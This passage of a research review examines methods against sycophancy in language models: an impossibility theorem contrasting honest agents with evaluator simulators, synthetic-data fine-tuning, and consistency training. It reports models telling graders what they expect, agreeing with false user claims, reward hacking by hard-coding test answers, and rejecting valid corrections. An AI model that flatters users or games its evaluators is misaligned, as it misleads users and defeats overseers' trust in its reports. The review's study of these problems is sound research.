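In training, the honest agent works out the sunshine from the gauge and is right on all 100 days. The simulator predicts what the evaluator will conclude, which gives the same 100 answers.

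Then the gauge jams at "dry". Both agents know this, but the evaluator doesn't. Of the 62 warm days, 54 are sunny, so the honest agent answers "sunny" on those. Of the 38 cool days, 32 are overcast, so it answers "overcast". It is right on 86 days. The simulator could reason the same way, but the evaluator sees a dry gauge every day, so the simulator answers "sunny" every day, even on the cool days, when its own diagram puts the chance of an overcast sky at 84%.

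| Out of 100 days | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training: marks from the evaluator | 100 | 100 |
| Training: true answers | 100 | 100 |
| Jammed gauge: marks from the evaluator | 62 | 100 |
| Jammed gauge: true answers | 86 | 60 |

The developers might add days with a jammed gauge to the training data. If the same evaluator marks the answers for those days, the honest agent loses 38 marks in every 100, and an agent can learn to reproduce the evaluator's mistakes. If the developers instead pay someone to look at the sky, the honest agent beats the simulator by 86 marks to 60. But an agent that predicts what the new observer will write down also scores 86. It would differ from the honest agent only if the observer began to fill in the record without looking at the sky.

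### Fine-tuning against sycophancy

Most fine-tuning against sycophancy gives feedback on outputs, so the diagram fits it well. In the invented antibiotic example, Y is the number of days of tablets that cures the patient, D is the model's answer, and a grader's verdict determines the reward. Adding an unsupported opinion to the prompt doesn't change what the grader believes, so it only adds cases where the honest model and the simulator give the same answer.

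A grader who relies on an outdated textbook makes learnable mistakes, so every robustly capable model trained on that grader's marks would answer "fourteen days." If the grader has read the trials and is wrong only about patients over 75, the impossibility theorem applies as long as the training data includes no such patients.

The lean towards agreement that Sharma and colleagues measured in labellers isn't always a learnable mistake in this sense. In the theorem, the evaluator's most likely verdict earns the reward. If 80% of labellers would mark the true answer as correct and flattery lowers that to 74%, the true answer still wins. The lean matters when labellers are almost evenly divided, because it can then make the false answer more likely to win.

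Economists have designed reward schemes in which people do best by revealing private information, such as auctions where the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to the bidder. Friedl and colleagues explain why this isn't enough. Such schemes take a person's goals as given and reward honesty on the spot, whereas training has to shape the goals themselves, because nobody rewards a deployed chatbot for each honest answer. This matters for proposals such as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which bases its method on one of these schemes, the Bayesian truth serum.

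### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem rules out only a guarantee of honesty. It is consistent with a strategy that produces an honest agent in 999 runs out of 1,000, and the proof does not give the probability of getting a simulator instead. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with an automatic checker and computes a ratio meant to predict whether a model learns to bluff. Runs with a ratio between 1.6 and 3.0 stayed 97% to 100% honest at every evaluation, while runs below a threshold near 1 collapse unless training improves the model's odds in time. That result covers one kind of task with a reliable checker, so it is weak evidence about advice that people grade.

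The abstract of the impossibility paper covers every feedback-based strategy "that depends only on agent behaviour", but the theorem also requires indifference, meaning that training may produce any top-scoring agent. This assumption already contains much of the conclusion, because training may then produce a dishonest agent whenever one is among the top scorers. The proof shows that one always is, provided the evaluator is wrong somewhere outside training.

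Real training algorithms are probably not indifferent, because they have an inductive bias. If that bias reliably favoured honest agents, feedback on answers could be enough. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, relies on how a model generalises from weaker to stronger oversight. But indifference depends on what the developers know, so they would need evidence that the bias favours honest agents before relying on it. Tests of a finished model have a similar problem. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of tests may not single out one explanation of a model's behaviour if some possible explanations agree on every test but differ elsewhere.

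The theorem's agents are also idealised. No real model is optimal under every shift, and a model that makes mistakes of its own may be partly honest and partly a simulator. The evaluator is idealised too, since it decides on the right answer before comparing it with the agent's. A real labeller reads the response first and may be persuaded by it, which gives a model another way to earn reward without being honest. The formalism assumes that people and the model describe the world with the same variables, so it leaves out the ontology mismatch that worried Christiano and colleagues. The proof also requires the two goals to diverge "substantially" but sets no threshold. An evaluator that is wrong about one harmless question in a million would hardly meet that description, though the proof treats any mistake outside training as sufficient.

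The proof does not cover feedback that draws on a model's internals, because the two agents could give the same answers but compute them differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest studying such feedback in further work. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had already built material for testing such methods. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then looked for patterns in the models' activations that still tracked the truth. Lie detectors can also supply a training signal. *The Deception Problem*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that models stayed honest when training heavily penalised detected lies and limited how far a model could move from an honest starting point. A detector still has to work on questions where nobody can check the answer, and if people supplied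 its training labels, it may have learned to detect what people would consider a lie.

The impossibility paper seems to have drawn no published reply so far. The closest thing to a counterpoint is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't cite it, although Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both. It proposes a system that only predicts, never pursues outcomes, and learns from text relabelled to show who claimed what. "A textbook states that patients need fourteen days" enters the data as a fact about the textbook, and the system has to infer separately whether patients do need fourteen days. Its developers could then ask the system what is true instead of what a doctor would write. Friedl and colleagues consider their impossibility theorem applicable to an earlier version of this design.

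Bengio and colleagues also bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, 10,000 independent errors that each occur in 1% of predictors would occur together in a fraction of 10 to the power −20,000. The bound doesn't assume independence, and a human simulator's errors are far from independent, because a single rule, "answer as the grader would", produces all of them. Such a predictor could therefore be much more common than the illustration suggests. They acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, and that their design only partly solves the problem of latent knowledge, because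 a network might hold beliefs that never appear in the statements it is trained to produce.

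## Synthetic data that teaches models to ignore the user's opinion

The impossibility theorem applies to training that grades a model's answers, which includes a widely copied fix for sycophancy. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's PaLM models on claims paired with a professor's opinion. The professor is right only half the time, so a model can do well either by judging each claim itself or by predicting the label that the dataset's annotators gave it.

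The Google DeepMind paper, revised in 2024, addresses a problem with instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as requests. After instruction tuning, the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often than before. Wei and colleagues suggest that the tuning data may not have distinguished opinions from instructions, so a model that learns to do what users ask may also learn to agree with them. Their remedy is to add data in which following the user's opinion gives the model no advantage.

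### How the data are made

The claims come from 17 public datasets for training and testing language skills. Each dataset pairs texts with labels, such as a film review with "positive sentiment", or two sentences with "entailment", meaning that one follows from the other. Other datasets cover paraphrases, news topics, irony and offensive language. The 17 datasets contain 1,736,834 pairs, about 60% of which concern entailment.

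A program turns each pair into a claim that the text is, or is not, an example of the label, choosing the true or false version at random. It then generates a speaker with a name from a list of 10,000, an age between 30 and 90, and a professorship and a doctorate in linguistics from highly ranked universities. It also chooses at random whether the professor agrees with the claim. In one example, Daniel Acevedo, a 69-year-old professor at Stanford, disagrees that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment. The model has to choose between "Agree" and "Disagree", and the target is "Agree" because the claim is true. A model that always sides with the professor, or always contradicts the professor, matches the target half the time.

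Before training, Wei and colleagues filtered the data by drawing 100,000 prompts at random, deleting the professor's introduction and opinion from each, and asking each model about the claims alone. If a model's answer differed from the dataset's label, they removed that prompt from that model's training set, so each model trained on its own subset.

They mixed the remaining prompts with ordinary instruction data, at a ratio of five to one, and trained four versions of Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned PaLM, for 1,000 steps. Training took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest, which has 540 billion parameters. The models needed some ordinary data to keep their gains on arithmetic. Training for more than 1,000 steps gradually brought back some of the sycophancy on questions of opinion.

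### Results on opinions and on arithmetic

Wei and colleagues measured the effect in two ways. In one test, the model reads a short biography that reveals the user's view, then answers a question about language research, philosophy or politics that has no correct answer. After the training, the four models' answers matched the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often. None of the training claims was a matter of opinion, so the effect had spread to a new type of question. It was larger on the language-research questions, whose wording resembles the training prompts, than on philosophy and politics.

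The other test contains 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Each adds two numbers between 1 and 50 and gives a total at least 100,000 times too large. With no opinion in the prompt, all the models except the smallest rejected these sums almost every time. When the prompt said that a mathematics professor agreed with the sum, they tended to agree as well. After the training, which included no mathematics, the three larger models rejected nearly all the sums, whether or not the professor endorsed them.

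The 8-billion-parameter model came to agree with every false sum. It also matched users 8.8% less often than before on the opinion questions, so the training would have looked like a success on that score alone. Wei and colleagues suspect that the model was too small to judge the training claims. It did little better than chance on the bare claims, and a model that guesses between "Agree" and "Disagree" is right about half the time, so the filter would keep about half of the claims even if the model knew none of the answers.

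The filter could also distort the data for a weak model. A model that says "Agree" to everything gets only the true claims right, so its filtered training set would contain only true claims, and the target would always be "Agree". This can't fully explain why the 8-billion-parameter model accepted the false sums, because it did so whether or not Wei and colleagues had filtered its data.

The arithmetic test includes no correct sums, so a model that rejected every claim would get a perfect score. Wei and colleagues left correct sums out because, in preliminary trials, the models, especially the small ones, couldn't reliably recognize them even when nobody offered an opinion. The balanced training data makes it unlikely that the larger models reject every claim, but the test could not have detected it if they did.

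### What the filter removes

Wei and colleagues filtered the data because they thought only claims the model could already judge correctly would teach it that the truth doesn't depend on the user's opinion. They give "foo + bar = baz" as an example of a claim no model could judge. Across many such claims, the target sometimes agrees with the professor and sometimes doesn't, with no pattern the model could learn. They expected a model trained on these claims to answer at random whenever a user gives an opinion.

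To test this, they retrained the smaller models without the filter, leaving out the largest model to save compute. The ordinary 62-billion-parameter model answered the false sums almost perfectly with the filter but erratically without it. The other 62-billion-parameter variant also did best with the filter.

The filter also affects whether training favours a truthful reporter or a simulator of the annotators. Suppose there are 1,000 claims, and the model agrees with the annotators' label on 900 of them. On another 70, the label is right and the model is wrong. On the remaining 30, the model is right and the label is wrong. One of those 30 might be the review "Great, another sequel", which a hurried annotator marked as positive and the model recognizes as sarcasm.

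A truthful reporter gives its own judgement, so it matches the labels on 900 of the 1,000 claims, while a perfect simulator of the annotators predicts what they wrote and matches all 1,000.

| Claims | Truthful reporter matches | Annotator simulator matches |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with wrong labels that the model judges correctly | 0 | 30 |
| 70 with right labels that the model judges wrongly | 0 | 70 |
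| 900 on which label and model agree | 900 | 900 |
| All 1,000, without the filter | 900 | 1,000 |
| The 900 left after the filter | 900 | 900 |

Without the filter, the truthful reporter misses the label on 10% of the claims, so ε is 0.1 in the inequality that follows from Christiano and colleagues' argument. With a penalty strength λ of 0.1, training favours the truthful reporter only if the simulator's penalty exceeds the reporter's by more than 1, which is 20 times the gap assumed in the earlier example. With the filter, ε is 0, and training favours the truthful reporter even if its penalty is only slightly lower than the simulator's.

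So the filter removes the pressure toward simulation. But it also removes the evidence that could distinguish the two models, because they would have answered differently only on the 100 claims it drops. A developer who looked only at the filtered training data would see 900 matches out of 900 from either model.

The example somewhat overstates the truthful reporter's disadvantage, because training can also change what a model believes. If the reporter learned from all 70 correct labels, it would match the labels on 970 claims, and the simulator would keep its advantage only on the 30 annotator errors. A more careful filter would therefore remove the 30 and keep the 70. Wei and colleagues' filter can't do this, because it detects only that the label and the model disagree. Someone would have to check the claims again to find out which is wrong.

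The example also assumes that the model's uncued answer is its own judgement. If the model was instead already imitating annotators when it answered the bare claims, it would match all 1,000 labels, the filter would drop nothing, and training would reward it for repeating the 30 mistakes. This is a realistic possibility for Flan-PaLM, because its instruction tuning had already used public language data with labels of this kind.

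Whether the model reports truthfully or simulates a better-informed human, every label that survives the filter matches the answer the model gives when the prompt doesn't include the user's opinion. Training then teaches the model to give the same answer when the prompt includes a professor's opinion. This doesn't push either kind of model to become the other.

The experiment without the filter gives a little evidence about how strong the pressure toward simulation is. If training on the unfiltered labels had made the 62-billion-parameter model good at simulating careful annotators, it should have rejected the false sums, because any annotator knows that 1 + 1 is not 956446. Its erratic answers fit Wei and colleagues' explanation better, since a model that can't predict the labels can't imitate the people who wrote them. But the training run was short, and a model trained for longer, or on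 more predictable errors, might behave differently.

### Why the two tests cannot separate the outcomes

If the filtered data fit both a truthful reporter and a simulator, experimenters would have to test which one the training produced. The tests need questions that the two models would answer differently and whose true answers the experimenters can check.

Anyone can check the false sums, but a truthful reporter and a model that simulates a careful person would give the same answer to all of them. The reporter rejects 1 + 1 = 956446 because it is false, and the simulator rejects it because a careful person would know it is false. A simulator fails this test only if it imitates John Doe.

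The opinion questions have the opposite defect. A truthful reporter and a simulated philosopher might well disagree about free will, but the experimenter has no correct answer to check them against. The score doesn't measure their disagreement either. Suppose a question has two options and half of the users hold each view. Any model that ignores the biography and gives every user the same answer matches half of them. The truthful reporter and the simulated philosopher would both score 50%, the same as random guessing, even if they gave opposite answers.

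Wei and colleagues also removed the biographies from the opinion questions and found that the models' answers then matched users' views about as often as random guessing would, both before and after training. This supports their conclusion that training changed how the models responded to a user's opinion but left their answers to questions without one mostly unchanged. It doesn't show where those answers came from.

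New claims from the same 17 datasets would make a somewhat better test, but many of them are unsuitable as well. Whether a post is offensive depends largely on how people take it, so the annotators' verdict nearly determines the answer. On such a claim, an annotator simulator would differ from a truthful reporter only when an annotator had been careless or unusual. Claims about entailment are more promising, because whether one sentence follows from another doesn't depend on people's opinions. To use them, an experimenter would need to find ones that the annotators got wrong, and could look among the claims that the filter discards.

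### Later comparisons

Other researchers have since tried the method on open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, usually as a baseline for their own methods. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, used Wei and colleagues' code, including the filter, on two Gemma-2 models. *BrokenMath* (2025) adapted the method to mathematical problems with false premises, using Qwen3-4B. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* used SmolLM3-3B to compare the method with a reward based on the Bayesian truth serum.

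| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Matches the user's view on language-research questions | 91.3% | 49.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Matches the user's view on language-research questions | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic answers to problems with false premises | 55.6% | 51.0% |
| Three 7B models | Correct answers when the user states a false claim | 6.8% to 11.5% | 20.1% to 23.8% |
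| SmolLM3-3B | Answers that change when the user gives an opinion | 24% | 1% |

The Gemma results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model only has to be large enough. The 2-billion-parameter model fell to the level of random guessing on the language-research questions and from 90.4% to 79.7% on philosophy. On politics it was already near 50% and stayed there. The 9-billion-parameter model hardly changed on any of the three. O'Brien and colleagues also found that tuning made the smaller model more willing to accept delusional statements, raising its score from 2.90 to 3.52. On 53 open-ended questions, it chose the sycophantic reply in 48.1% of the relevant cases, up from 37.0%. With so few questions, the second increase may be noise, but a model that had learned to judge claims for itself should not get worse on either measure.

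The training made the three 7-billion-parameter models more accurate when users stated false claims, but they still scored far below the 48.4% to 56.7% they reached without such claims. It recovered only 22% to 39% of the lost accuracy. It also transferred badly to cases where the user challenges an answer the model has already given. LLaMA2 kept its correct answer in only 8.2% of those cases after the training, down from 12.4% before it. Models tuned this way also often reject corrections from users who are right.

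For mathematics, *BrokenMath* drew on theorem collections and competition problems. In its training set, 90% of the examples dealt with sycophancy, and the rest were valid problems, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to refuse. After training, the model detected false premises more often and solved 37.9% of problems, up from 33.4%, but it often failed to work out what the original problem was. *BrokenMath* concludes that this kind of tuning helps somewhat but is not enough by itself.

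Wei and colleagues' method produced its largest gains on the two tests whose prompts were most like the training template. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes their result as a reduction in opinion-driven sycophancy on language tasks, which is narrower than their own claim that the method can help "in a variety of settings".

A model that reported what it took to be true would hold to a correct answer when a user challenged it, and so would a model that simulated a confident expert. LLaMA2 did not, which counts against both outcomes. Many of these small models have probably learned something narrower, which is to disregard a user's opinion when it appears in a familiar form.

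The result for SmolLM3-3B is much stronger, and the conditions suited the method. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* used 1,000 true/false questions, with 800 for training and 100 for the final test. The model was trained on each question both with and without the user's claim, and the target was always the correct answer. Its sycophancy score fell from 0.24 to 0.01, so one answer in 100 still changed. Accuracy rose from 77% to 99% when the user made a claim, and by one point when the user did not. With a system prompt that was not used in training, the sycophancy score was 0.02. Each figure comes from a single training run.

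This version of the method keeps every training question, including those where the model and the label disagree, so the labels can pull the model towards the views of whoever wrote them. ChatGPT drafted the questions and answers, and the researchers checked them. The topics include common myths, which an ordinary user may believe but a careful person rejects. These questions can show whether a model follows the user, but not whether it reports the truth or simulates the researchers, because either kind of model would reject the myth.

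If ChatGPT and the researchers shared a mistaken belief, it could appear in both the training answers and the test key, and a truthful reporter that knew the right answer would be marked wrong. The tuned model matched the key on 99 of 100 answers, so it can have disagreed with the researchers in this way at most once.

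## Consistency training, which uses the model's own answer as the target

Training on labels teaches the model the judgement of whoever produced them, whether annotators or researchers checking ChatGPT's work. Consistency training needs no labels. Developers ask the model a question without the user's opinion, then train it to respond the same way when the prompt includes the opinion. The method assumes that the answer given without the opinion is better, but includes no step to check this.

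### Copying the uncued response

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced BCT, the simpler form of the method, in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They studied bias in a model's reasoning as well as in its answers. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the user suggests an option, that reasoning often argues for the option without mentioning the suggestion.

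They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo in three steps.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question with no opinion in the prompt, and keep its response.
2. Add a line in which the user suggests one of the options, chosen at random.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the response from step 1 when it receives the prompt from step 2.

The loss is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | cued prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the words, or pieces of words, in the uncued response, and p is the probability the model now gives to each one. Suppose the whole response is the letter C, and the cue has cut its probability to 0.2. The loss is then 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

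The suggestion is random and therefore sometimes right, which keeps the model from learning to reject whatever the user proposes. Chua and colleagues mixed 10,000 of these examples with 10,000 ordinary instructions, which the model had also answered itself. As a control, they trained a second copy on its own responses to prompts without suggestions.

The table shows how many percentage points more often a model chose a wrong option when something in the prompt pointed to it, on questions from datasets that weren't used in training. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, it shows how often the model changed its answer. Of the cues in the table, BCT trained only on the one in the first row.

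| Misleading feature | Before | Control | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an option | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Earlier example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square beside the wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong answer already placed in the model's reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Misleading outcomes in questions about bets | 34 | 33 | 25 |
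| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

Across the eight untrained features, the average fell from 43 to 27, compared with 38 for the control, so the model learned something broader than ignoring one sentence. It resisted "Are you sure?" much better, but the training hardly helped with arguments for a wrong option, perhaps because the model copies flawed steps from them. The training also didn't make answers more consistent across rewordings of the same question.

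General ability changed little. Accuracy without a suggestion fell from 61.7% to 59.4%, and the control's fell almost as much, to 59.9%. The instruction-following score went from 8.35 to 8.41. When the user suggested a wrong option, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 59.0%, close to the 59.4% ceiling set by the trained model's answers without a suggestion.

### Matching the activations

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues tried to make the model process the question as if the opinion weren't there. These models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token of the prompt, and every layer adds to it. This list is called the residual stream, and its values are called activations.

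The Google DeepMind team first tested the idea without training. They recorded the activations of the small model Gemma 2 2B on an uncued prompt, then swapped them in while the model processed the cued prompt. The model avoided the user's wrong option 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the swap. Swapping a single layer in the middle of the network raised the figure only to 65%.

Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches the model to produce the uncued activations by itself. Its loss is the average, over layers l and token positions t, of

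‖h(cued prompt, l, t) − h₀(uncued prompt, l, t)‖².

Here h is an activation in the model being trained when it reads the cued prompt, and h₀ is the matching activation in a fixed copy of the original model when it reads the uncued prompt. The loss is the average squared distance between them. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, usually the question and its options, because matching every position made training unstable. ACT uses only prompts, so the model never trains on a target response.

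Irpan and colleagues compared ACT and BCT on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini's extended reasoning switched off. One baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response (here, the model's uncued one) relative to a rejected one (its cued one). The other was training on responses that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written for Chua and colleagues, which Irpan and colleagues call stale data. They tried several learning rates for each method and reported the best run.

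The first figure in each table cell is the percentage of MMLU questions on which the model avoided the wrong option the user suggested. The second is its accuracy on the same test without suggestions.

| Model | Before | Stale data | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
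| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

BCT made every model less sycophantic, by 3 to 13 points, and changed accuracy by less than two points either way. ACT reduced sycophancy about as much in the Gemma models but barely changed it in Gemini, whose accuracy fell 2.5 points. DPO worked best on the smallest model and made Gemini more sycophantic. Training on GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses lowered Gemini's accuracy by 24 points, so targets from a weak model can make a strong model much less accurate.

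The gains look smaller when compared with a model that ignores the user's suggestion entirely. Before training, Gemma 3 27B got 18.6% of questions wrong when they were asked without a suggestion. If the suggestion is equally likely to be any of the three wrong options, a fully invariant model would match it on about 6% of questions and avoid it on 94%. BCT raised Gemma's score from 67.8% to 79.5%, less than half of the way to 94%. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 97% for Gemini, and BCT covered about 30% of the distance to it.

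In the training data Irpan and colleagues describe, the user always prefers a wrong option, so the model could partly succeed by avoiding whatever the user suggests. The sycophancy test also contains only wrong suggestions, so it wouldn't detect this strategy.

For sycophancy, the paper tested only the kind of cue it had trained on. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that BCT trained only on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals, also reduced sycophancy in Gemma 3 27B. But BCT that taught the model to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers made it worse at refusing jailbreaks. They picked their strongest interventions for these comparisons, so weaker ones may carry over less.

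ACT and BCT also change the model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, its activations on cued and uncued prompts moved further apart even as its answers converged. A model can therefore stop following the user's opinion while still processing prompts that contain it quite differently from prompts that don't, and the sycophancy score would not measure this difference.

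### Models that were already sycophantic

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that consistency training usually made sycophancy worse. At the UK AI Security Institute, they built 108 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, from seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The four flaws were reward hacking, emergent misalignment, spurious correlation and sycophancy. Reward hacking means exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, for example by hard-coding the answers to a program's tests. In emergent misalignment, narrow training on something like risky financial advice leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated questions. Spurious correlation means relying on an accidental clue, here the word "ambiance" in restaurant reviews. The sycophantic models were trained on about 20 problems in which users gave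 a correct greatest common divisor and the model confirmed it, and they then tended to confirm incorrect ones too.

Africa and Mani tried seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. In the other five, the model itself writes new training answers, for example by producing three answers and keeping the one it is most confident in, or by revising its own draft. None of these five removes the user's opinion from the prompt.

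The main measure was the share of training runs that reduced the flaw. Across all seven methods, 72% of runs reduced emergent misalignment, 63% reduced reward hacking, and 50% reduced spurious correlation. Only 25% of the 174 sycophancy runs reduced sycophancy. ACT raised the sycophancy rate by 18.8 points on average and lowered it in only two of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10 points on average but lowered it in seven of 20 runs, so the average increase could be chance.

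They explain the pattern by how stable each flaw is. A reward-hacking model cheats in many different ways, so its answers vary across samples and prompts, and training for agreement tends to remove the cheating. Sycophantic replies follow a rigid template of validation and praise, so training for agreement reinforces them. To check this, they compared the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model to the same prompts. The gap was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

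They also proved that if higher-scoring answers are more often misaligned, keeping the highest-scoring of several answers makes the misalignment worse, and more so with more candidates. In practice the scores had little to do with misalignment, so this couldn't account for most of the changes. Sycophancy may be an exception. It hardly changed (−0.7 points) when the models trained on one answer per prompt, with nothing scored or selected, but it rose by 7.8 points when they revised their own drafts.

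A footnote reconciles these results with the DeepMind paper. Irpan and colleagues started from ordinary assistants whose uncued answers were usually sound, while the organisms were already sycophantic, and "their self-generated clean completions often contain the misaligned behavior itself." The study's Llama results support this explanation: sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in models without instruction tuning but barely changed (−0.2) in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani therefore advise developers to fix sycophancy before applying consistency training.

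The footnote fits the BCT and ACT results less well. In the study's example pair, the uncued prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and includes no answer from the user for the model to agree with. The cued prompt also ends in different words, and the study's versions of both losses compare only the overlapping ends of the two sequences, so it is hard to tell what these pairs taught the models. The evidence better supports the conclusion that consistency training carries over to cued prompts whatever the uncued responses contain.

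### What training does to a simulator

In the invented infection example, BCT's target for every version of the question is fourteen days for the doctor simulator and seven days for the truthful reporter. Both models already give those answers, so their loss is close to zero and training barely changes them. Training changes models that follow or contradict the user, and the result depends on where their uncued answers came from. If a follower's uncued answer imitates a textbook, BCT turns the model into a better-informed human simulator with a perfect score on sycophancy tests.

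One advantage of consistency training over labels is that it doesn't push a truthful reporter towards a labeller's mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, it can use the 100 that Wei and colleagues' filter throws away, with the model's own answers as targets. A truthful reporter then keeps its correct answers on the 30 where the annotators were wrong, but it also keeps its mistakes on the 70 where it was wrong, and now repeats them whatever the user says.

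The impossibility theorem covers only feedback on behaviour, so it does not apply to ACT, which works on activations. But ACT's target is the model's own activations on the uncued prompt. If the model answers that prompt by working out what a doctor would write, ACT trains it to do the same with the cued prompt.

Consistency training could even remove an honest answer. Consider a hypothetical model that gives the textbook answer of fourteen days by default, but answers seven when a patient's remark that "seven days is enough" leads it to consider the trials. The BCT target is fourteen, so the loss would penalize the model's only honest answer. The sycophancy tests that Chua, Irpan and their colleagues ran wouldn't reveal this problem, because the user's suggestion in those tests is always wrong.

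Chua and colleagues recommend BCT for questions where nobody can check the reasoning. They read 971 of the models' responses to MMLU questions whose answers they couldn't judge. The share of responses that argued coherently for the misleading option fell from 27.2% to 15.1% after BCT. They regard consistency as the main requirement for faithful reasoning, which describes what actually drove the answer. That is a fair goal, but a model that always reasons "the textbooks recommend fourteen days, so fourteen" meets it.

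### When the user's opinion is evidence

A user's opinion is sometimes relevant, but consistency training always treats it as irrelevant. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that a particular patient needs more than seven days of tablets, and the user says, "I think this patient needs longer." How much the model should change its estimate depends on who the user is.

Suppose the user who says the patient needs a longer course is a neighbour, who would say so 60% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it were not. Before the user's opinion is considered, the probability that the patient needs longer is 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by 60/50, or 1.2, which gives 3.6 to 7, a probability of 34%. A truthful reporter should still recommend seven days. If the user is a hospital pharmacist with the patient's records, who would say so 90% of the time if it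 were true and 15% of the time if it were not, the multiplier is 6. The odds become 18 to 7, a probability of 72%, and a truthful reporter should recommend a longer course. A model that ignores opinions stays at 30% in both cases.

In BCT's training data, the model is right to ignore the user's suggestions because they are random. A suggestion is equally likely to name an option whether or not that option is right, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds should not change. The model makes a mistake if it later ignores a pharmacist's suggestion in the same way.

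A model that shifts its estimate by the right amount isn't necessarily a truthful reporter. Careful doctors also listen to pharmacists, so a model simulating one would shift its estimate too, but it would start from the doctor's estimate instead of its own.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as moving further towards the user's belief than that belief justifies as evidence. It uses Bayes' rule as a standard rather than a description of how models work, because in ordinary conversation nobody knows the model's initial confidence or exactly how informative the user is. *BASIL* measures the gap between a model's stated probabilities and those Bayes' rule gives. Sycophancy consistently increased the error when a model already moved too far on the evidence alone, but usually reduced it, by accident, when the model moved too little. For instance, a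 model that should reach 72% might stop at 50% on the evidence alone but reach 65% with sycophancy, so removing the sycophancy would make its estimate worse.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* found that anti-sycophancy fine-tuning left models rejecting most valid corrections. It also tested two alternatives. Asking LLaMA2 to reason step by step raised its acceptance of valid corrections to 75.2%, but it stayed sycophantic because it rationalized false suggestions as readily as true ones. Models trained with the paper's own reinforcement learning method each accepted between 64.8% and 79.6% of valid corrections while still resisting wrong opinions.

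Yielding to unsupported pressure and updating on real evidence may be hard to separate inside a model. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* found that the two rely on overlapping neurons and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens). Adjusting a model's activations to suppress only the yielding gave modest gains that varied between models. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly treated sycophancy and stubbornness as separate problems, and aims to reduce both at once by steering the model's attention.

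Some of the apparent conflict may come from short replies. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a model can't finish reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction. With enough room to reason, the two are no longer linked in this way, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Irpan and colleagues ran Gemini with its extended reasoning off, where a loss of useful updating seems most likely. They acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much. Chua and colleagues found one sign of this, a drop in accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0% after BCT on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistake exactly.

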